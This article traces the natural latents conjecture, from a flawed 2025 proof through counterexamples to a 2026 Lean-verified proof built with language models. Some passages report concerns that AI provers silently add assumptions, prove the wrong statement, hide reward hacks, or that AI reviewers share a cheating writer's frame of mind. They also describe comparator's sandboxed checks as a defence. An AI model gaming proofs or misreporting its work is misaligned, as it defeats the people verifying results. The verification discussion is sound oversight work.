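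Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar violations in their own experiments, with nearly all the probability on one outcome, and had also dismissed them as numerical error. Their suspicion was reasonable, because the lemma fails most clearly when some probabilities are extremely small, and a computer working to about 16 significant figures can then lose most of its accuracy when it subtracts nearly equal numbers. But a search that avoids very small probabilities may find no violations. In the fire alarm example, the ratio doesn't exceed nine until the probability of a fire falls to about one in 50 billion.

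Gillen and Harwood settled the matter by switching to SymPy, a program that can calculate to as many digits as the user asks for, and finding that the violations remained. SymPy turned out to have a bug that occasionally reduced its precision without warning, and they later moved to Mathematica. Wentworth and Lorell congratulated them on checking.

The earlier numerical search had apparently confirmed the lemma, but the authors had explained away the few results that contradicted it. Those results were the most informative ones, because a single counterexample disproves a universal claim, however many tests it has passed.

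### A second gap

Gillen and Harwood objected to the lemma, but the merging argument doesn't work as written either. According to that argument, if a latent has I(Λ;X1|X2) = 0, then some function of X2 has all three errors no larger than the latent's. A case with two careless clerks is a counterexample.

Suppose both clerks watch the same fair coin toss, and each independently records it wrongly 11% of the time. Let X2 be the toss, X1 the first clerk's record and Λ the second clerk's record. The records are independent given the toss, so I(Λ;X1|X2) is zero, as the argument requires. Apart from relabelling, the only functions of X2 are a constant and a copy of the toss. The table gives each function's error in bits.

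| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy error given the toss | Redundancy error given the first record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second clerk's record | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| A constant | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| A copy of the toss | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

For the clerk's record, these are the stochastic errors, which the merging argument is supposed to preserve. Neither function of the toss keeps both nonzero errors at or below 0.21 bits, so removing the noise from the second record increases at least one of them.

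Any Pareto optimal latent minimizes some weighted total of the errors, but the proof fails because some of the weights may have to be zero. When I(Λ;X1|X2) is zero, a small change to the latent increases it only in proportion to the square of the change, while the other errors can fall in proportion to the change itself. A small enough change then reduces the total, however large the weight on I(Λ;X1|X2), unless the weights α and β are both zero. But if they are, the equation that justified merging reduces to 0 = 0 and does not constrain the latent.

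This may explain why a reader who found the Pareto step annoying could not bypass it. They tried several simple transformations of the resampled latent to make its overlapping values give the same distribution for X1, but none worked. In the clerks example, the largest error for a copy of the toss is about 2.3 times that for the second clerk's record. A correct argument would have to allow for an increase like this, so repairing the resampling lemma alone would not have restored the 9ε theorem.

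### What the error changed

Without the lemma, Wentworth and Lorell no longer had a proof that a good stochastic natural latent implies a good deterministic one. They had planned to stop using stochastic latents almost entirely. Their proposed search for triples of variables in datasets also lost its justification, because nothing guaranteed that a nearly deterministic relationship underlay each triple.

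The error also undermined a claim in the post accompanying Wentworth and Lorell's September 2025 paper. They had written that the new proof let them use deterministic natural latents "without sacrificing generality". They later added an update: "Nope, that proof turned out to have a fatal flaw". The error did not affect the paper's translation theorem.

While investigating the counterexamples, they initially thought there was a more than 80% chance that the flaw was fatal to "a pretty big chunk of our theory". They also wondered whether KL divergence was the wrong way to measure a latent's errors.

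Gillen and Harwood were more hopeful, because the counterexamples refute only one method of constructing a deterministic latent, resampling. The conjecture requires only that some good deterministic latent exists. In the fire alarm example, the original latent is already deterministic, with a largest error of 2s bits, and resampling makes it worse. One of the two spent much of the following week looking for a counterexample to the conjecture itself, by finding the best stochastic and deterministic latents for one distribution after another. The deterministic error was always within a factor of two of the stochastic one.

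## Attempts to repair the proof

Wentworth and Lorell spent the rest of October 2025 trying to save the resampling argument, first with a different lemma and then with a different measure of error. Gillen and Harwood dropped resampling and looked for direct limits on how good a stochastic latent could be. None of this led to a general proof.

### Chaining the redundancy conditions

Resampling a latent from X2 makes one redundancy condition hold exactly. According to the failed lemma, the other condition would then nearly hold too. Wentworth and Lorell replaced the lemma with a claim they called chainability, which is that imposing both conditions on a distribution, one after the other, still gives a good approximation of the original.

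Imposing the first condition means predicting Λ from X2 alone. Imposing the second on the result means predicting Λ from X1 alone, by first guessing X2 and then using that guess to predict Λ:

R[Λ|X1] = Σ P[X2|X1] · P[Λ|X2], summed over the values of X2

Let R be the distribution that combines this prediction with the true distribution of the observables. The theorem is that its divergence from the true distribution is at most the sum of the two original errors:

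D(P‖R) ≤ I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1)

The proof has three steps:

1. Split the divergence in two by inserting P[Λ|X1], the best prediction from X1. The first part is the average of log₂(P[Λ|X1,X2] / P[Λ|X1]), which is I(Λ;X2|X1). The second part is the average of log₂(P[Λ|X1] / R[Λ|X1]).
2. Both predictions in the second part are averages over X2 with the same weights, P[X2|X1]. P[Λ|X1] is the average of P[Λ|X1,X2], and R[Λ|X1] is the average of P[Λ|X2].
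3. Apply the log-sum inequality, which holds for any positive numbers aᵢ and bᵢ: Σ aᵢ log(aᵢ/bᵢ) ≥ (Σ aᵢ) log(Σ aᵢ / Σ bᵢ). It implies that averaging two sets of predictions in the same way can't increase the divergence between them. The second part is therefore at most the average of log₂(P[Λ|X1,X2] / P[Λ|X2]), which is I(Λ;X1|X2).

KL divergences don't usually add up like this. Wentworth and Lorell had been looking for a true distance that would agree with KL divergence at the point they cared about, then found the direct proof after an evening of discussion with a language model. The stochastic conditions are symmetric in X1, X2 and Λ, so the same argument covers one redundancy condition followed by mediation. Wentworth and Lorell had also hoped for a version for any collection of Bayes nets, but Lorell found numerical counterexamples to it.

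The theorem is true, but it doesn't replace the lemma, because it limits how far R is from the original distribution, and the 2025 proof needed a limit on how far R is from the resampled one. The fire alarm example, in which a fire and a false alarm each have probability s, shows how different the two distances can be. The original errors add up to 2s bits. The divergence from the original distribution to R is about 1.7s, within the theorem's limit. The divergence from the resampled distribution to R is about 20s when s is one in a trillion, and the multiple of s grows as fires become rarer.

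### Changing the measure of error

Wentworth and Lorell also considered whether they had been measuring errors the wrong way. Their first idea was to compare only predictions about the observables, by summing over the latent Λ before calculating the divergence. Gillen pointed out that this makes the redundancy conditions trivial. Imposing one changes only how Λ depends on the observables, so the error is always zero after summing over Λ.

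Mediation has a similar problem. Suppose X1 and X2 are two independent fair coins and Λ records whether they match. Given Λ, each coin determines the other, so the ordinary mediation error is 1 bit. But if we force the coins to be independent given Λ and then sum over Λ, we get two independent fair coins again, so the new measure gives an error of zero.

The second idea led to a theorem. On 31 October 2025 Lorell published *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. The **Jensen–Shannon divergence** between two distributions U and V compares each of them with their average, M = (U+V)/2:

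JS(U‖V) = ½ D(U‖M) + ½ D(V‖M)

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to choose between two distributions, U and V, then draws a sample from the chosen one. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the information that the sample gives about the toss. It is zero if the distributions are identical and 1 bit if they never produce the same outcome.

The square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence is a true distance, so it obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going from one distribution to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. The failed proof also added up distances, but it then had to convert the total back into a KL divergence, which was the invalid step. Lorell's theorem uses Jensen–Shannon divergence for both the original errors and the new ones, so it needs no conversion.

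Let a be the original error of the redundancy condition that resampling imposes, b the error of the other redundancy condition, and m the mediation error, all measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence. After resampling, the first error is zero. The route to a limit on the second has three steps:

1. Go from the resampled distribution back to the original. The distance is √a.
2. Go from the original to the version in which Λ depends on X1 alone. The distance is √b.
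3. Go from there to R. The distance is at most √a, because these two distributions are averages of the two in the first step, and averaging can't move distributions further apart.

The new redundancy error is therefore at most (2√a + √b)². A similar argument shows that the new mediation error is at most (2√a + √m)². If all the original errors equal ε, both bounds are 9ε, the same as in the failed lemma. Lorell also gave a simpler but looser bound of 5(a + b + m) on each new error.

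In the fire alarm example, the original latent's only nonzero error is about 0.62s bits by this measure. After resampling, the other redundancy error is about 0.56s bits, which is slightly smaller however rare fires are.

KL divergence behaves differently because the log ratio for a single outcome has no upper limit. In that example, a resampled latent of "fire" during a false alarm gives a log ratio of about 40 bits when s is one in a trillion. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two. That average is always at least half of either one, so the log ratio can't exceed 1 bit.

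Lorell tested the new limits on systems of three binary variables, using both random distributions and an optimizer that searched for violations, and found none. A reader had Claude write a similar search, which also found none, and then test the older, false lemma as a control. Claude reported counterexamples to that lemma. These checks were a sensible precaution after the problem with the first lemma, but the support for the new theorem comes from its proof.

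The theorem doesn't restore the August 2025 result. Resampling was only the first stage of that argument, and the resampled latent is still noisy. The second stage, merging the latent's values, also had a gap and relied on equations specific to KL divergence. A small Jensen–Shannon error doesn't guarantee a small KL error, so the theorem can't be used to prove the original conjecture without further work.

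### Which measure is right?

Lorell was unsure whether to switch the whole theory to Jensen–Shannon divergence. He called KL divergence a strong default with many useful properties, and Jensen–Shannon divergence "somewhat ad-hoc". He wanted a principled reason for choosing between them.

One reader objected to wanting a symmetric measure at all. They argued that KL divergence measures how much is lost by modelling a true distribution with a false one, so anyone who wishes it were symmetric is probably using the wrong measure. Another reader asked what this could mean when the probabilities are subjective and neither distribution is the true one. A third defended KL divergence for this theory because it measures how much worse the wrong model is at compressing and predicting data, so we should expect minds to keep it small when they choose their concepts.

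The third reader's argument is persuasive because the natural abstraction hypothesis is a claim about which concepts efficient predictors will adopt. Jensen–Shannon divergence is also a poor measure of how much a latent leaves out. Suppose two observables are identical strings of random bits and the latent is a constant. For 10-bit strings, the mediation error is 10 bits by KL divergence and 0.99 bits by Jensen–Shannon. For 1,000-bit strings, the errors are 1,000 bits and 1 bit, respectively.

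The ceiling can be an advantage when comparing two observers, though. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* had already suggested in 2024 that two distributions with a small KL divergence might not be close. In its channel example, the KL divergence between Alice's and Bob's predictions is 50 bits, which is small compared with the million-bit message. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is almost exactly 1 bit, its maximum, which better reflects how little the predictions agree. The theory may need different measures for different purposes. That question was still open when the first conjecture was proved, and the proof used the original KL errors.

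### Bounding the two errors separately

On 8 January 2026, Harwood and Gillen published an account of their attempts to prove the conjecture. They worked out the errors of constants and copies, then bounded the redundancy errors of every other function of the observables. If f is any function of X1 and X2, then H(f|X1) is at most H(X2|X1), because someone who knows X1 needs only X2 to work out f. Likewise, H(f|X2) is at most H(X1|X2).

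These limits say nothing about stochastic latents. Harwood and Gillen also needed to show that, for some fixed n, the largest error of every stochastic latent is at least

(1/n) · min[I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2), H(X2|X1)]

They first tried to prove this by contradiction. They supposed that all three of a latent's errors were below this value, and tried to show that any two of these inequalities would contradict the third. They failed, and invited someone more comfortable with information-theoretic inequalities to try.

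#### Why convexity didn't help

Their next attempt used the fact that we can build a noisy latent by choosing at random between noise-free ones. Let R and S now stand for two ways of assigning a latent to the observables. With probability a we use R, and otherwise we use S:

P[Λ|X1,X2] = a · R[Λ|X1,X2] + (1−a) · S[Λ|X1,X2]

Imposing a redundancy condition on the mixture gives the same result as imposing it on each of the two distributions and then mixing them with the same weights. KL divergence is convex, so the divergence between two mixtures with the same weights is at most the weighted average of the divergences between their parts. The redundancy error of the mixed latent is therefore at most the weighted average of the errors of R and S.

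Convexity gives an upper bound on a stochastic error in terms of two deterministic ones, but Harwood and Gillen needed a lower bound.

The coin and the careless clerk show how much smaller it can be. Let R be a copy of the toss and S a copy with heads and tails swapped. Each has a redundancy error of 0.50 bits, because the record doesn't quite determine the toss. If we choose between R and S with equal probability, the result is pure noise, and its redundancy errors are zero. But the noise leaves all the shared information unexplained, so any useful lower limit must also take account of mediation. Harwood and Gillen acknowledged that mediation doesn't mix in the same simple way.

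They also tried "reverse Jensen" inequalities, which limit how far the error of a mixture can fall below the average. These gave results of the form

stochastic error ≥ k · (deterministic error) − c

where k and c are positive. Because of the c, the result is useless for small errors. Even if a stochastic latent were perfect, the inequality would allow every deterministic latent to have an error of c/k. The bounty required a limit that shrinks to zero along with the stochastic error.

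#### The bit-string barrier

The commenter's earlier example of two bit strings with a common half shows that no lower limit of this kind can hold in general. All three quantities in the minimum are 1,000 bits, but the smallest possible stochastic error is zero, which is less than 1,000/n for every n. The example also satisfies all three of Harwood and Gillen's inequalities at once, so the contradiction they had looked for doesn't exist, and they accepted the point.

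The barrier also arises without long strings. Suppose each observable can be 1, 2 or 3. Half the time both equal 3, and otherwise each is independently 1 or 2 with equal probability. A constant latent leaves 1 bit of shared information unexplained, and a copy of either observable has a redundancy error of 0.5 bits. Whether the value is 3 is an exact natural latent.

Each example has a perfect deterministic latent, so neither counts against the conjecture itself. A proof is difficult because it has to find the common part when noise blurs its boundary.

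### Numerical searches and the binary case

Harwood and Gillen also looked for counterexamples. For each distribution of the observables, they used an optimizer to find the stochastic latent with the lowest total error and the deterministic latent with the lowest, then compared the two errors. When the observables and the latent were all binary, the worst ratio they found was about 1.82.

For observables with three values, they used one program to choose distributions and another to find the best latents for each. The largest ratios clustered around 1.79, apart from a few higher ones that arose because the second program had missed the best latent.

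The second figure shows that the search was incomplete. Any pair of binary observables is also a pair of three-valued observables that never take their third value, so the worst ratio for three values can't be lower than the worst ratio for two. Harwood and Gillen warned that their optimizer often got stuck and that this got much worse as the number of values grew. If it gets stuck while looking for the best stochastic latent, the computed ratio is too low. A reader of Lorell's *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* (August 2026) later raised the worst known ratio to at least 1.948.

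The searches were better evidence against a counterexample that was easy to find than against one whose observables took many values, because nobody could search the larger cases reliably. If the conjecture were false, the ratios might grow only as the number of values increased. Harwood and Gillen considered the evidence moderately strong, partly because the conjecture is true when all the errors are zero and seemed to be true under Jensen–Shannon divergence.

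#### An almost complete proof for two fair coins

For one family of distributions, Harwood and Gillen came close to a proof. They considered two binary observables, each equally likely to take either value, with a single number δ setting how strongly they are related:

P[both heads] = P[both tails] = ¼ + δ

P[heads, tails] = P[tails, heads] = ¼ − δ

When δ is positive, this is the coin and clerk example with an error rate of ½ − 2δ. The best deterministic latent is a copy of the coin if the clerk is fairly reliable, and a constant otherwise. The best stochastic latent they found is a fresh fair toss when the coin and the record disagree. When the coin and the record agree, it matches them with a probability that depends on the error rate. The table gives the total errors in bits, calculated from this rule.

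| Clerk's error rate | Stochastic total | Deterministic total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.067 | 0.081 | 1.21 |
| 5% | 0.198 | 0.286 | 1.44 |
| 11% | 0.275 | 0.500 | 1.82 |
| 15% | 0.281 | 0.390 | 1.39 |
| 20% | 0.252 | 0.278 | 1.10 |
| 25% | 0.189 | 0.189 | 1.00 |

The ratio peaks at 1.818, when δ is about 0.195 and the clerk is wrong 11% of the time. At this error rate, a constant and a copy are equally bad. At error rates above 25%, the best latent of either kind is a constant, so the two totals are equal.

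At the peak, the stochastic latent matches the coin and the record 94.9% of the time when they agree. Its mediation error is 0.07 bits and its redundancy errors are 0.10 bits each. The hidden coin from the earlier example explains the correlation perfectly but has a total error of 0.36 bits, so leaving a little of the correlation unexplained gives a lower total error.

The bounty was based on the largest error rather than the total, and by that measure the gap is wider. Reducing the 94.9% to 93.8% makes the stochastic latent's three errors equal, at about 0.092 bits. For any function of the coin and the record, the largest error is at least 0.25 bits, about 2.7 times as much.

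Harwood and Gillen used Mathematica to check that any small change to their stochastic latent would increase its total error. They hadn't ruled out a very different latent with a lower total error, but they expected to do so fairly easily by checking every other point where the error stops changing. Their calculation also covered only latents with two values, so a complete proof would have to cover latents with more.

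### Preserving mutual information

Another approach was to ask what a deterministic latent would have to preserve. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* shows that if Λ is a function of the observables, two equations give all its errors:

H(Λ|X1) + H(Λ|X2) = 2H(Λ) − [I(X1;Λ) + I(X2;Λ)]

I(X1;X2|Λ) = I(X1;X2) + H(Λ) − [I(X1;Λ) + I(X2;Λ)]

The expression in square brackets is the same in both. Among latents with the same entropy, the one with the largest sum of information about each observable therefore has both the lowest mediation error and the lowest total redundancy error. The entropy controls the trade-off between these errors, since a latent with higher entropy can explain more but is harder to determine from one observable. The post suggests that maximizing the sum may be an easier way to search for natural latents on a computer than working with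 the conditions directly.

This suggests a way to replace a noisy latent Λ with a noise-free one, Λ′. Look for a function of the observables whose entropy equals the information Λ has about both observables together, and which has as much information about each observable separately as Λ does. Its mediation error is then the same as that of Λ. Its redundancy errors are also the same, because

H(Λ′|X1) = I(Λ;X1,X2) − I(Λ;X1) = I(Λ;X2|X1)

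The conjecture would follow at once if such a function always existed, but it doesn't. In the example of the coin and the clerk, it would have a total error of 0.275 bits, the same as the best stochastic latent, but every function of the two has an error of at least 0.50 bits. The four possible outcomes can be grouped in only 15 ways, so we can't choose a function's entropy freely. The function could therefore preserve the information only approximately, and proving that an approximate one always exists is about as hard as the original problem.

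### Gaussian observables

In mid-2026, a series of posts addressed the conjecture for Gaussian observables, for which most of the theory's quantities have exact formulas. *Introduction: Gaussian Natural Latents* announced that in this case a good stochastic latent implies a deterministic one whose error is at most a fixed multiple of the stochastic latent's error, with the proof to follow.

The calculations start with canonical correlation analysis, which turns two lists of Gaussian measurements into independent pairs, each with its own correlation. For a single pair with correlation ρ, the redundancy errors of a latent that explains all of the correlation must add up to at least log₂(1+ρ) bits. As ρ approaches 1, this minimum approaches 1 bit, or half a bit for each observable. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* extends this result to latents that leave some of the correlation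 unexplained, and gives the smallest possible redundancy error for each unexplained amount.

A fixed factor is plausible for a single pair of measurements. If their correlation is weak, a constant latent leaves little unexplained. If it is strong, we can use one measurement as the latent, rounded to steps about as large as the typical difference between the two. The error is then about 2 bits however strong the correlation is, and even the best stochastic latent has an error of about a fifth of a bit.

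With many pairs, the best approximate latent reduces every correlation above a certain level to that level and ignores weaker ones. For example, if the correlations are 0.99, 0.9 and 0.3 and the level is 0.5, the latent explains enough of the first two to leave a correlation of 0.5 in each, and contains nothing about the third. This avoids the bit-string barrier, because the latent can treat each part of the data separately. But it requires dividing the data into independent pairs, which isn't possible for most distributions. The introduction calls Gaussian variables a toy case and says that the universe is not even approximately Gaussian.

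Harwood and Gillen had no good leads on a general proof at the end of their January post. They thought that an automated theorem prover might find a proof within a year or two, and that the conjecture would make a good test case. Lorell never managed to fix the old proof, and in the summer of 2026 he began working on a new one with language models and Lean.

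## The machine-checked proof of August 2026

On 11 August 2026 Lorell posted a new proof of the first conjecture as a set of Lean files. The theorem is that for any two observables with finitely many values, there is a function Γ of X1 and X2 such that

I(X1;X2|Γ) + H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2) ≤ C · [ I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1) ]

for every latent Λ, with C = 1771. The left side is Γ's total deterministic error and the square brackets contain Λ's total stochastic error.

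### What the theorem covers

The observables can have any finite number of values. Two batches of die rolls qualify, as does any measurement a computer stores to a fixed number of digits, but Gaussian variables don't, because they vary continuously. The same C applies however many values there are, which settles a doubt about observables with many values that the numerical searches of January 2026 had left open.

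A single Γ works against every latent. This is not a much stronger claim than the bounty asked for, because the left side doesn't involve Λ, so the function with the lowest total error works in every comparison. For each distribution, the theorem therefore compares two numbers, the lowest deterministic total and the lowest stochastic total. For the coin and the careless clerk, these are 0.50 and about 0.275 bits. A lowest deterministic total exists because there are finitely many ways to group the outcomes. There are infinitely many stochastic latents, so Lorell's files also include a proof that one of them attains the minimum.

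The bounty set a single limit, ε, on all three errors, so a latent with errors of 0.18, 0.18 and 0 bits counted the same as one with three errors of 0.18 bits. The new theorem's bound depends on the sum of the errors, so it gives a better guarantee for the first latent. Lorell called this form stronger than the one he and Wentworth had been aiming for. But the theorem's constant is so large that the guarantee is far looser than the 2ε or 3ε they had asked for. If every stochastic error is at most ε, the total is at most 3ε, and the theorem guarantees only that each of Γ's errors is at most 5,313ε.

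Total errors are convenient for the translation theorem because its bound is a sum of errors. If Alice's stochastic latent has a total error of t bits and Bob's mediation error is δ, then Bob has at most δ + 1771t bits of uncertainty about Γ.

In most of the examples, however, a factor of 1771 is too large to be useful. A constant latent always has a total error of I(X1;X2), so the theorem improves on a constant only if some stochastic latent has a total error below I(X1;X2)/1771. Two batches of 1,000 die rolls share about 15 bits, so the threshold is about 0.008 bits, and the die's exact bias has a total error of about 5 bits, far above it. For two copies of a million-bit message, the threshold is higher, at about 565 bits.

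The theorem still shows that as the best stochastic error shrinks to zero, the best deterministic error must shrink at least in proportion. This rules out the outcome that would have damaged the theory most, a family of distributions in which the best stochastic error approaches zero while the ratio of the best deterministic error to it grows without limit.

### A month with language models

Lorell spent about a month trying different ways to produce proofs with frontier language models. The models translated informal mathematics into Lean (autoformalization) and searched for proofs that Lean would accept. Lean returns an error when a step fails, so a model can revise its attempt without waiting for a person to find the mistake.

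This feedback matters because a language model can produce a long, plausible argument that contains a gap. Another researcher had spent about two weeks asking Claude Fable for a proof of the same result and another week asking it to formalize one. The researcher gave up after the model had found and fixed flaws dozens of times, unable to tell how much of the work was real.

Lean would also have caught the error in the failed proof of August 2025. The invalid step treated KL divergence and a squared distance as approximately equal. Lean would have required a precise inequality, for example that the KL divergence is at most 2.1 times Σ(√P − √Q)² whenever that sum is small enough. Gillen and Harwood's two-outcome example shows that this inequality is false, so no proof of it could have compiled.

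Lorell compared his method to that of Resolution, a nonprofit investing heavily in automating alignment research. Resolution's founders expect theory to make more automation possible, partly because a principled approach gives researchers better filters for choosing directions. Lean is a very strict filter for proofs, but it doesn't help researchers choose which theorem to prove.

Lorell published no prose version of the proof, which he called "not suitable for even impolite human company". He hadn't studied its internals closely either, and he saw not having to as both a drawback and an advantage of Lean.

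### Maximal correlation and Hölder's inequality

One of the first improvements to the proof lowered the constant. According to a summary Claude wrote for a reader, its main tools are maximal correlation, a bilinear form, Hölder's inequality and the distribution in which X1 and X2 are independent but keep their marginal distributions.

**Maximal correlation** measures the strongest relationship that anyone can find between two observables by assigning numbers to their values. If f assigns a number to each value of X1 and g does the same for X2, it is

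ρ = maximum of the average of f(X1) · g(X2)

where f and g must each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. For the coin and the clerk, the best choice is +1 for heads and −1 for tails. The product is +1 when the record is right and −1 when it is wrong, so ρ = 0.89 − 0.11 = 0.78.

*Generalized Common Informations* (2016) explains that ρ equals 1 exactly when the observables have some non-trivial function in common, and is above 0 exactly when their Wyner common information is positive. The first condition means that the outcomes split into at least two blocks, as they do in the exact case of the conjecture. For Gaussian variables, ρ is the absolute value of the ordinary correlation, so they have no non-trivial function in common unless that correlation is perfect. *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (2022) suggests that this is essentially why Gács and Körner called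 their paper "Common information is far less than mutual information".

The block label collapses at the first error, but ρ is still 0.999998 if the clerk makes one mistake in a million. This makes ρ a natural quantity to study when the conditions hold only approximately.

Karakasis and Saad point out that two functions with a correlation of 1 may capture only part of what the observables share. In their example of two systems watching an intersection, "person or vehicle" has a correlation of 1 but doesn't separate light vehicles from heavy ones. The shared part can also be tiny. If two logbooks agree perfectly about an event with a one in a billion chance and are otherwise unrelated, ρ is 1 but the books share only about 0.00000003 bits. A proof about errors in bits therefore has to account for how often things happen as well as how closely they are related.

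The average of f(X1) · g(X2) is a **bilinear form**, an expression that doubles if we double either f or g. If f(X1) and g(X2) each average 0, it can't exceed ρ times the product of their standard deviations. This limits how often two people can agree on a yes-or-no question if one answers from X1 and the other from X2. If each says yes half the time, they agree with probability at most (1+ρ)/2. In the coin example, that is 89%, which is how often the clerk is right. This kind of limit is relevant to deterministic latents because anyone who sees either observable should be able to work out the latent's value.

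**Hölder's inequality** limits the average of a product by the sizes of its two factors. For any p and q greater than 1 with 1/p + 1/q = 1,

average of |f·g| ≤ (average of |f|ᵖ)^(1/p) · (average of |g|^q)^(1/q)

With p = q = 2 it becomes the familiar inequality that keeps correlations between −1 and 1. A larger p gives more weight to rare outcomes on which f is very large. Some control over rare outcomes is essential because they made the resampling lemma fail.

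Products of this kind arise from mediation because, given the value of a latent that mediates exactly, the probability of each pair of values is a factor for X1 times a factor for X2. All the tools in Claude's summary work with one function of each observable, and Claude warned that they might not extend easily to three or more observables.

### Did Lorell prove the right theorem?

One commenter said the AI might have proved something other than what Lorell intended, which in their experience can happen even with short, simple proofs. Another had seen AI systems add assumptions to make a proof easier. If the proof assumed that each observable has only two values, for instance, it would leave the general conjecture unproved. If no distribution satisfied the assumptions, any constant would be provable, including zero.

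Lean can't detect such a mistake. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how much successful compilation overstates the accuracy of statements that language models translate into Lean. They counted a translation as faithful only if it compiled and two language models from different families both judged that it matched the original.

A person can often check the statement directly. For example, *Three Conjectures on Binary Channels for the Doubly Symmetric Binary Source* (2026), which is about the same kind of source as the coin and the clerk, has a self-contained Lean file for its statements. The file defines a channel as a two-by-two table of probabilities, and mutual information as the sum of the two separate entropies minus the joint entropy. Someone who knows the subject can compare these definitions with a textbook without reading the proofs.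 A reader checked the statement of Lorell's theorem and the definitions it depends on in the same way, and thought they were correct.

#### An independent statement

The best evidence that Lorell's Lean statement matched the conjecture came from someone who had written their own Lean version, without AI, before Lorell announced the proof. A small amount of connecting code was enough to derive this version from Lorell's files. If Lorell's version had contained an extra assumption or a convenient definition of entropy, the derivation should have failed, unless both people had independently made the same mistake. The kernel also checks the connecting code, so it needs no human review.

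The same person then ran the result through comparator, the tool that the Lean manual recommends for untrusted proofs. Rute (2025) had outlined the idea behind such a tool on the Lean community's forum and, in *Does anyone use Comparator?*, encouraged people to try the beta version. According to Lean's timeline, comparator launched in June 2026, two months before Lorell's announcement.

According to the documentation for Lean's *Comparator*, the tool checks that every definition used in the theorem's statement is the same in the trusted file and the submission, so that the submission can't give "entropy" a different meaning. Compiling a Lean file can run code inside it, so *Comparator* compiles both files in a sandbox, which restricts what that code can change on the computer. The documentation warns users not to compile the submission beforehand, since doing so might change the theorem stated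 in the trusted file.

Someone still has to write the trusted file. In a forum discussion in October 2025, Lean users worried about subtle hacks in long proofs from AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, and wanted a tool to extract the statement and definitions for a person to read. Böving (2025), who developed comparator, replied that generating the trusted file automatically from an AI's work seemed like an easy mistake to make. For the natural latents theorem, a person had written the trusted statement before the proof was public, so the AI systems that produced the proof had no influence over the statement.

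That person concluded that they didn't have to trust any AI output. They still had to trust their own statement and the software and computer that checked the proof. Lean's public Kernel Arena runs different proof checkers on valid and invalid proofs and ranks them first by how few invalid proofs they accept.

#### The axioms

Readers also checked what the proof takes for granted. For one of the later versions, Claude Opus 5 rebuilt everything from a clean copy, searched for missing proofs, and found that the result depended on exactly the three standard axioms:

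- **Propositional extensionality:** two statements that imply each other are equal.
- **Quotient soundness:** if we group objects by some relation, related objects belong to the same group.
- **Choice:** if a set isn't empty, we can pick a member of it.

This list does not include an axiom that the results of compiled code are correct. Proofs that involve large calculations often add that axiom so that they can run the calculations as compiled code, which is faster. *Three Conjectures on Binary Channels for the Doubly Symmetric Binary Source* instead has the kernel evaluate its two large calculations, one of which checks an inequality on 88 separate intervals.

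The audit also found a mismatch between the announcement and the code. The reader who submitted that version had announced a constant of 698, and the files did contain a valid theorem with that number. But the main theorems, which other people would import and use, still had 1771. All the proofs were valid, but someone who checked only that the files compiled could have misunderstood what the main theorem said.

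#### AI systems as reviewers

Another reader asked two AI systems, Sol and Opus, to look for exploits and compare the formal statement with the intended one. They found no problems. The reader joked that the result must be real unless all the AI systems were conspiring. Someone replied that they wouldn't need to conspire, because reading AI-written text might put the reviewers in the same frame of mind as the system that wrote it. If that system had been cheating and hiding it, they might do the same.

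With a human-written statement and comparator in place, the case for the theorem doesn't depend on the model reviewers' opinion. This matters because a model reviewing another's work may make the same mistakes, even if the two models come from different companies.

### A proof without an explanation

The proof made readers more certain that the theorem is true but did not help them understand why. One reader asked Lorell why the problem was so "cursed" and suggested two explanations. The first was that there might be a missing intermediate theory that would make the proof short and elegant, in which case the Lean files might contain hints of its concepts. The second was that the conjecture might be unnatural and provable only by an equally contrived argument, in which case the proof might point towards a better conjecture. Lorell replied that he had no idea but hoped a simpler proof would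 soon provide some insight.

Maximal correlation gives some support to the first explanation. It is related to Gács and Körner's common information, which corresponds to exact determinism, and to Wyner's, which corresponds to exact mediation, so part of the language may already exist. But so far it only shows whether each kind of common information is present, and the conjecture is about how many bits of error remain.

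The constant, 1771, looks arbitrary, which fits the second explanation. Lorell declined to explain where it comes from, and his own experiments suggested that the true value is nearer 2. The difference must come from steps in the proof that use looser bounds than necessary. One commenter expected a nearly optimal bound to reveal much more about the structure of the problem, because a proof of a loose bound can rely on mechanisms that have little to do with the problem. Another reader disliked adding up the errors and would have preferred to hold mediation fixed while bounding redundancy, but the strictest version of that idea turned out to be false, so the sum does more than make the proof easier.

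Some mathematicians worry about this kind of proof even when it is correct. For a long time, solving a famous conjecture was good evidence that someone had found a new idea that others could use elsewhere. A machine can now settle such a conjecture without giving anyone an idea to use, and formalizing the proof doesn't change that. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), which is concerned with oversight, argues that experts can't keep up by reading as AI-written arguments become more superhuman, so formal checking in systems such as Lean becomes more important.

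How much the missing explanation matters depends on what the theorem is for. Wentworth and Lorell wanted it partly so that they could work with deterministic latents without losing generality. A correct proof is enough for that, although the size of the constant still matters. The readable proof of 2025 was misleading. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* had presented it as a source of qualitative new insights, but the main one, the merging argument, was wrong.

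A proof that Γ exists is not enough to find it in real data. One could in principle try every function of the observables, but the number of ways to group their outcomes grows from 15 for two binary observables to 21,147 for two with three values each, and to more than 10 billion for two with four. Lorell therefore listed a constructive proof, one that shows how to build Γ, among the things he would most like to have.

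A researcher who had tried to prove the conjecture with AI promised to spend as long as it took to understand the proof if anyone could reduce the constant to a small number. Readers later made that reduction, and one of them rewrote the whole argument and published it with a blueprint, a written outline to follow alongside the Lean code.

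## How large the constant is and which stronger versions fail

Any finite C is enough to show that the best deterministic error shrinks along with the best stochastic one, but the bound is useful for a particular pair of observables only if C times the stochastic error is small. Suppose a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 bits. With C = 1771, the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 17.7 bits. With C = 96, the lowest value that readers had proved by late August 2026, the guarantee is 0.96 bits. If C could be lowered to 2, roughly the value Lorell's experiments suggested, it would be 0.02 bits.

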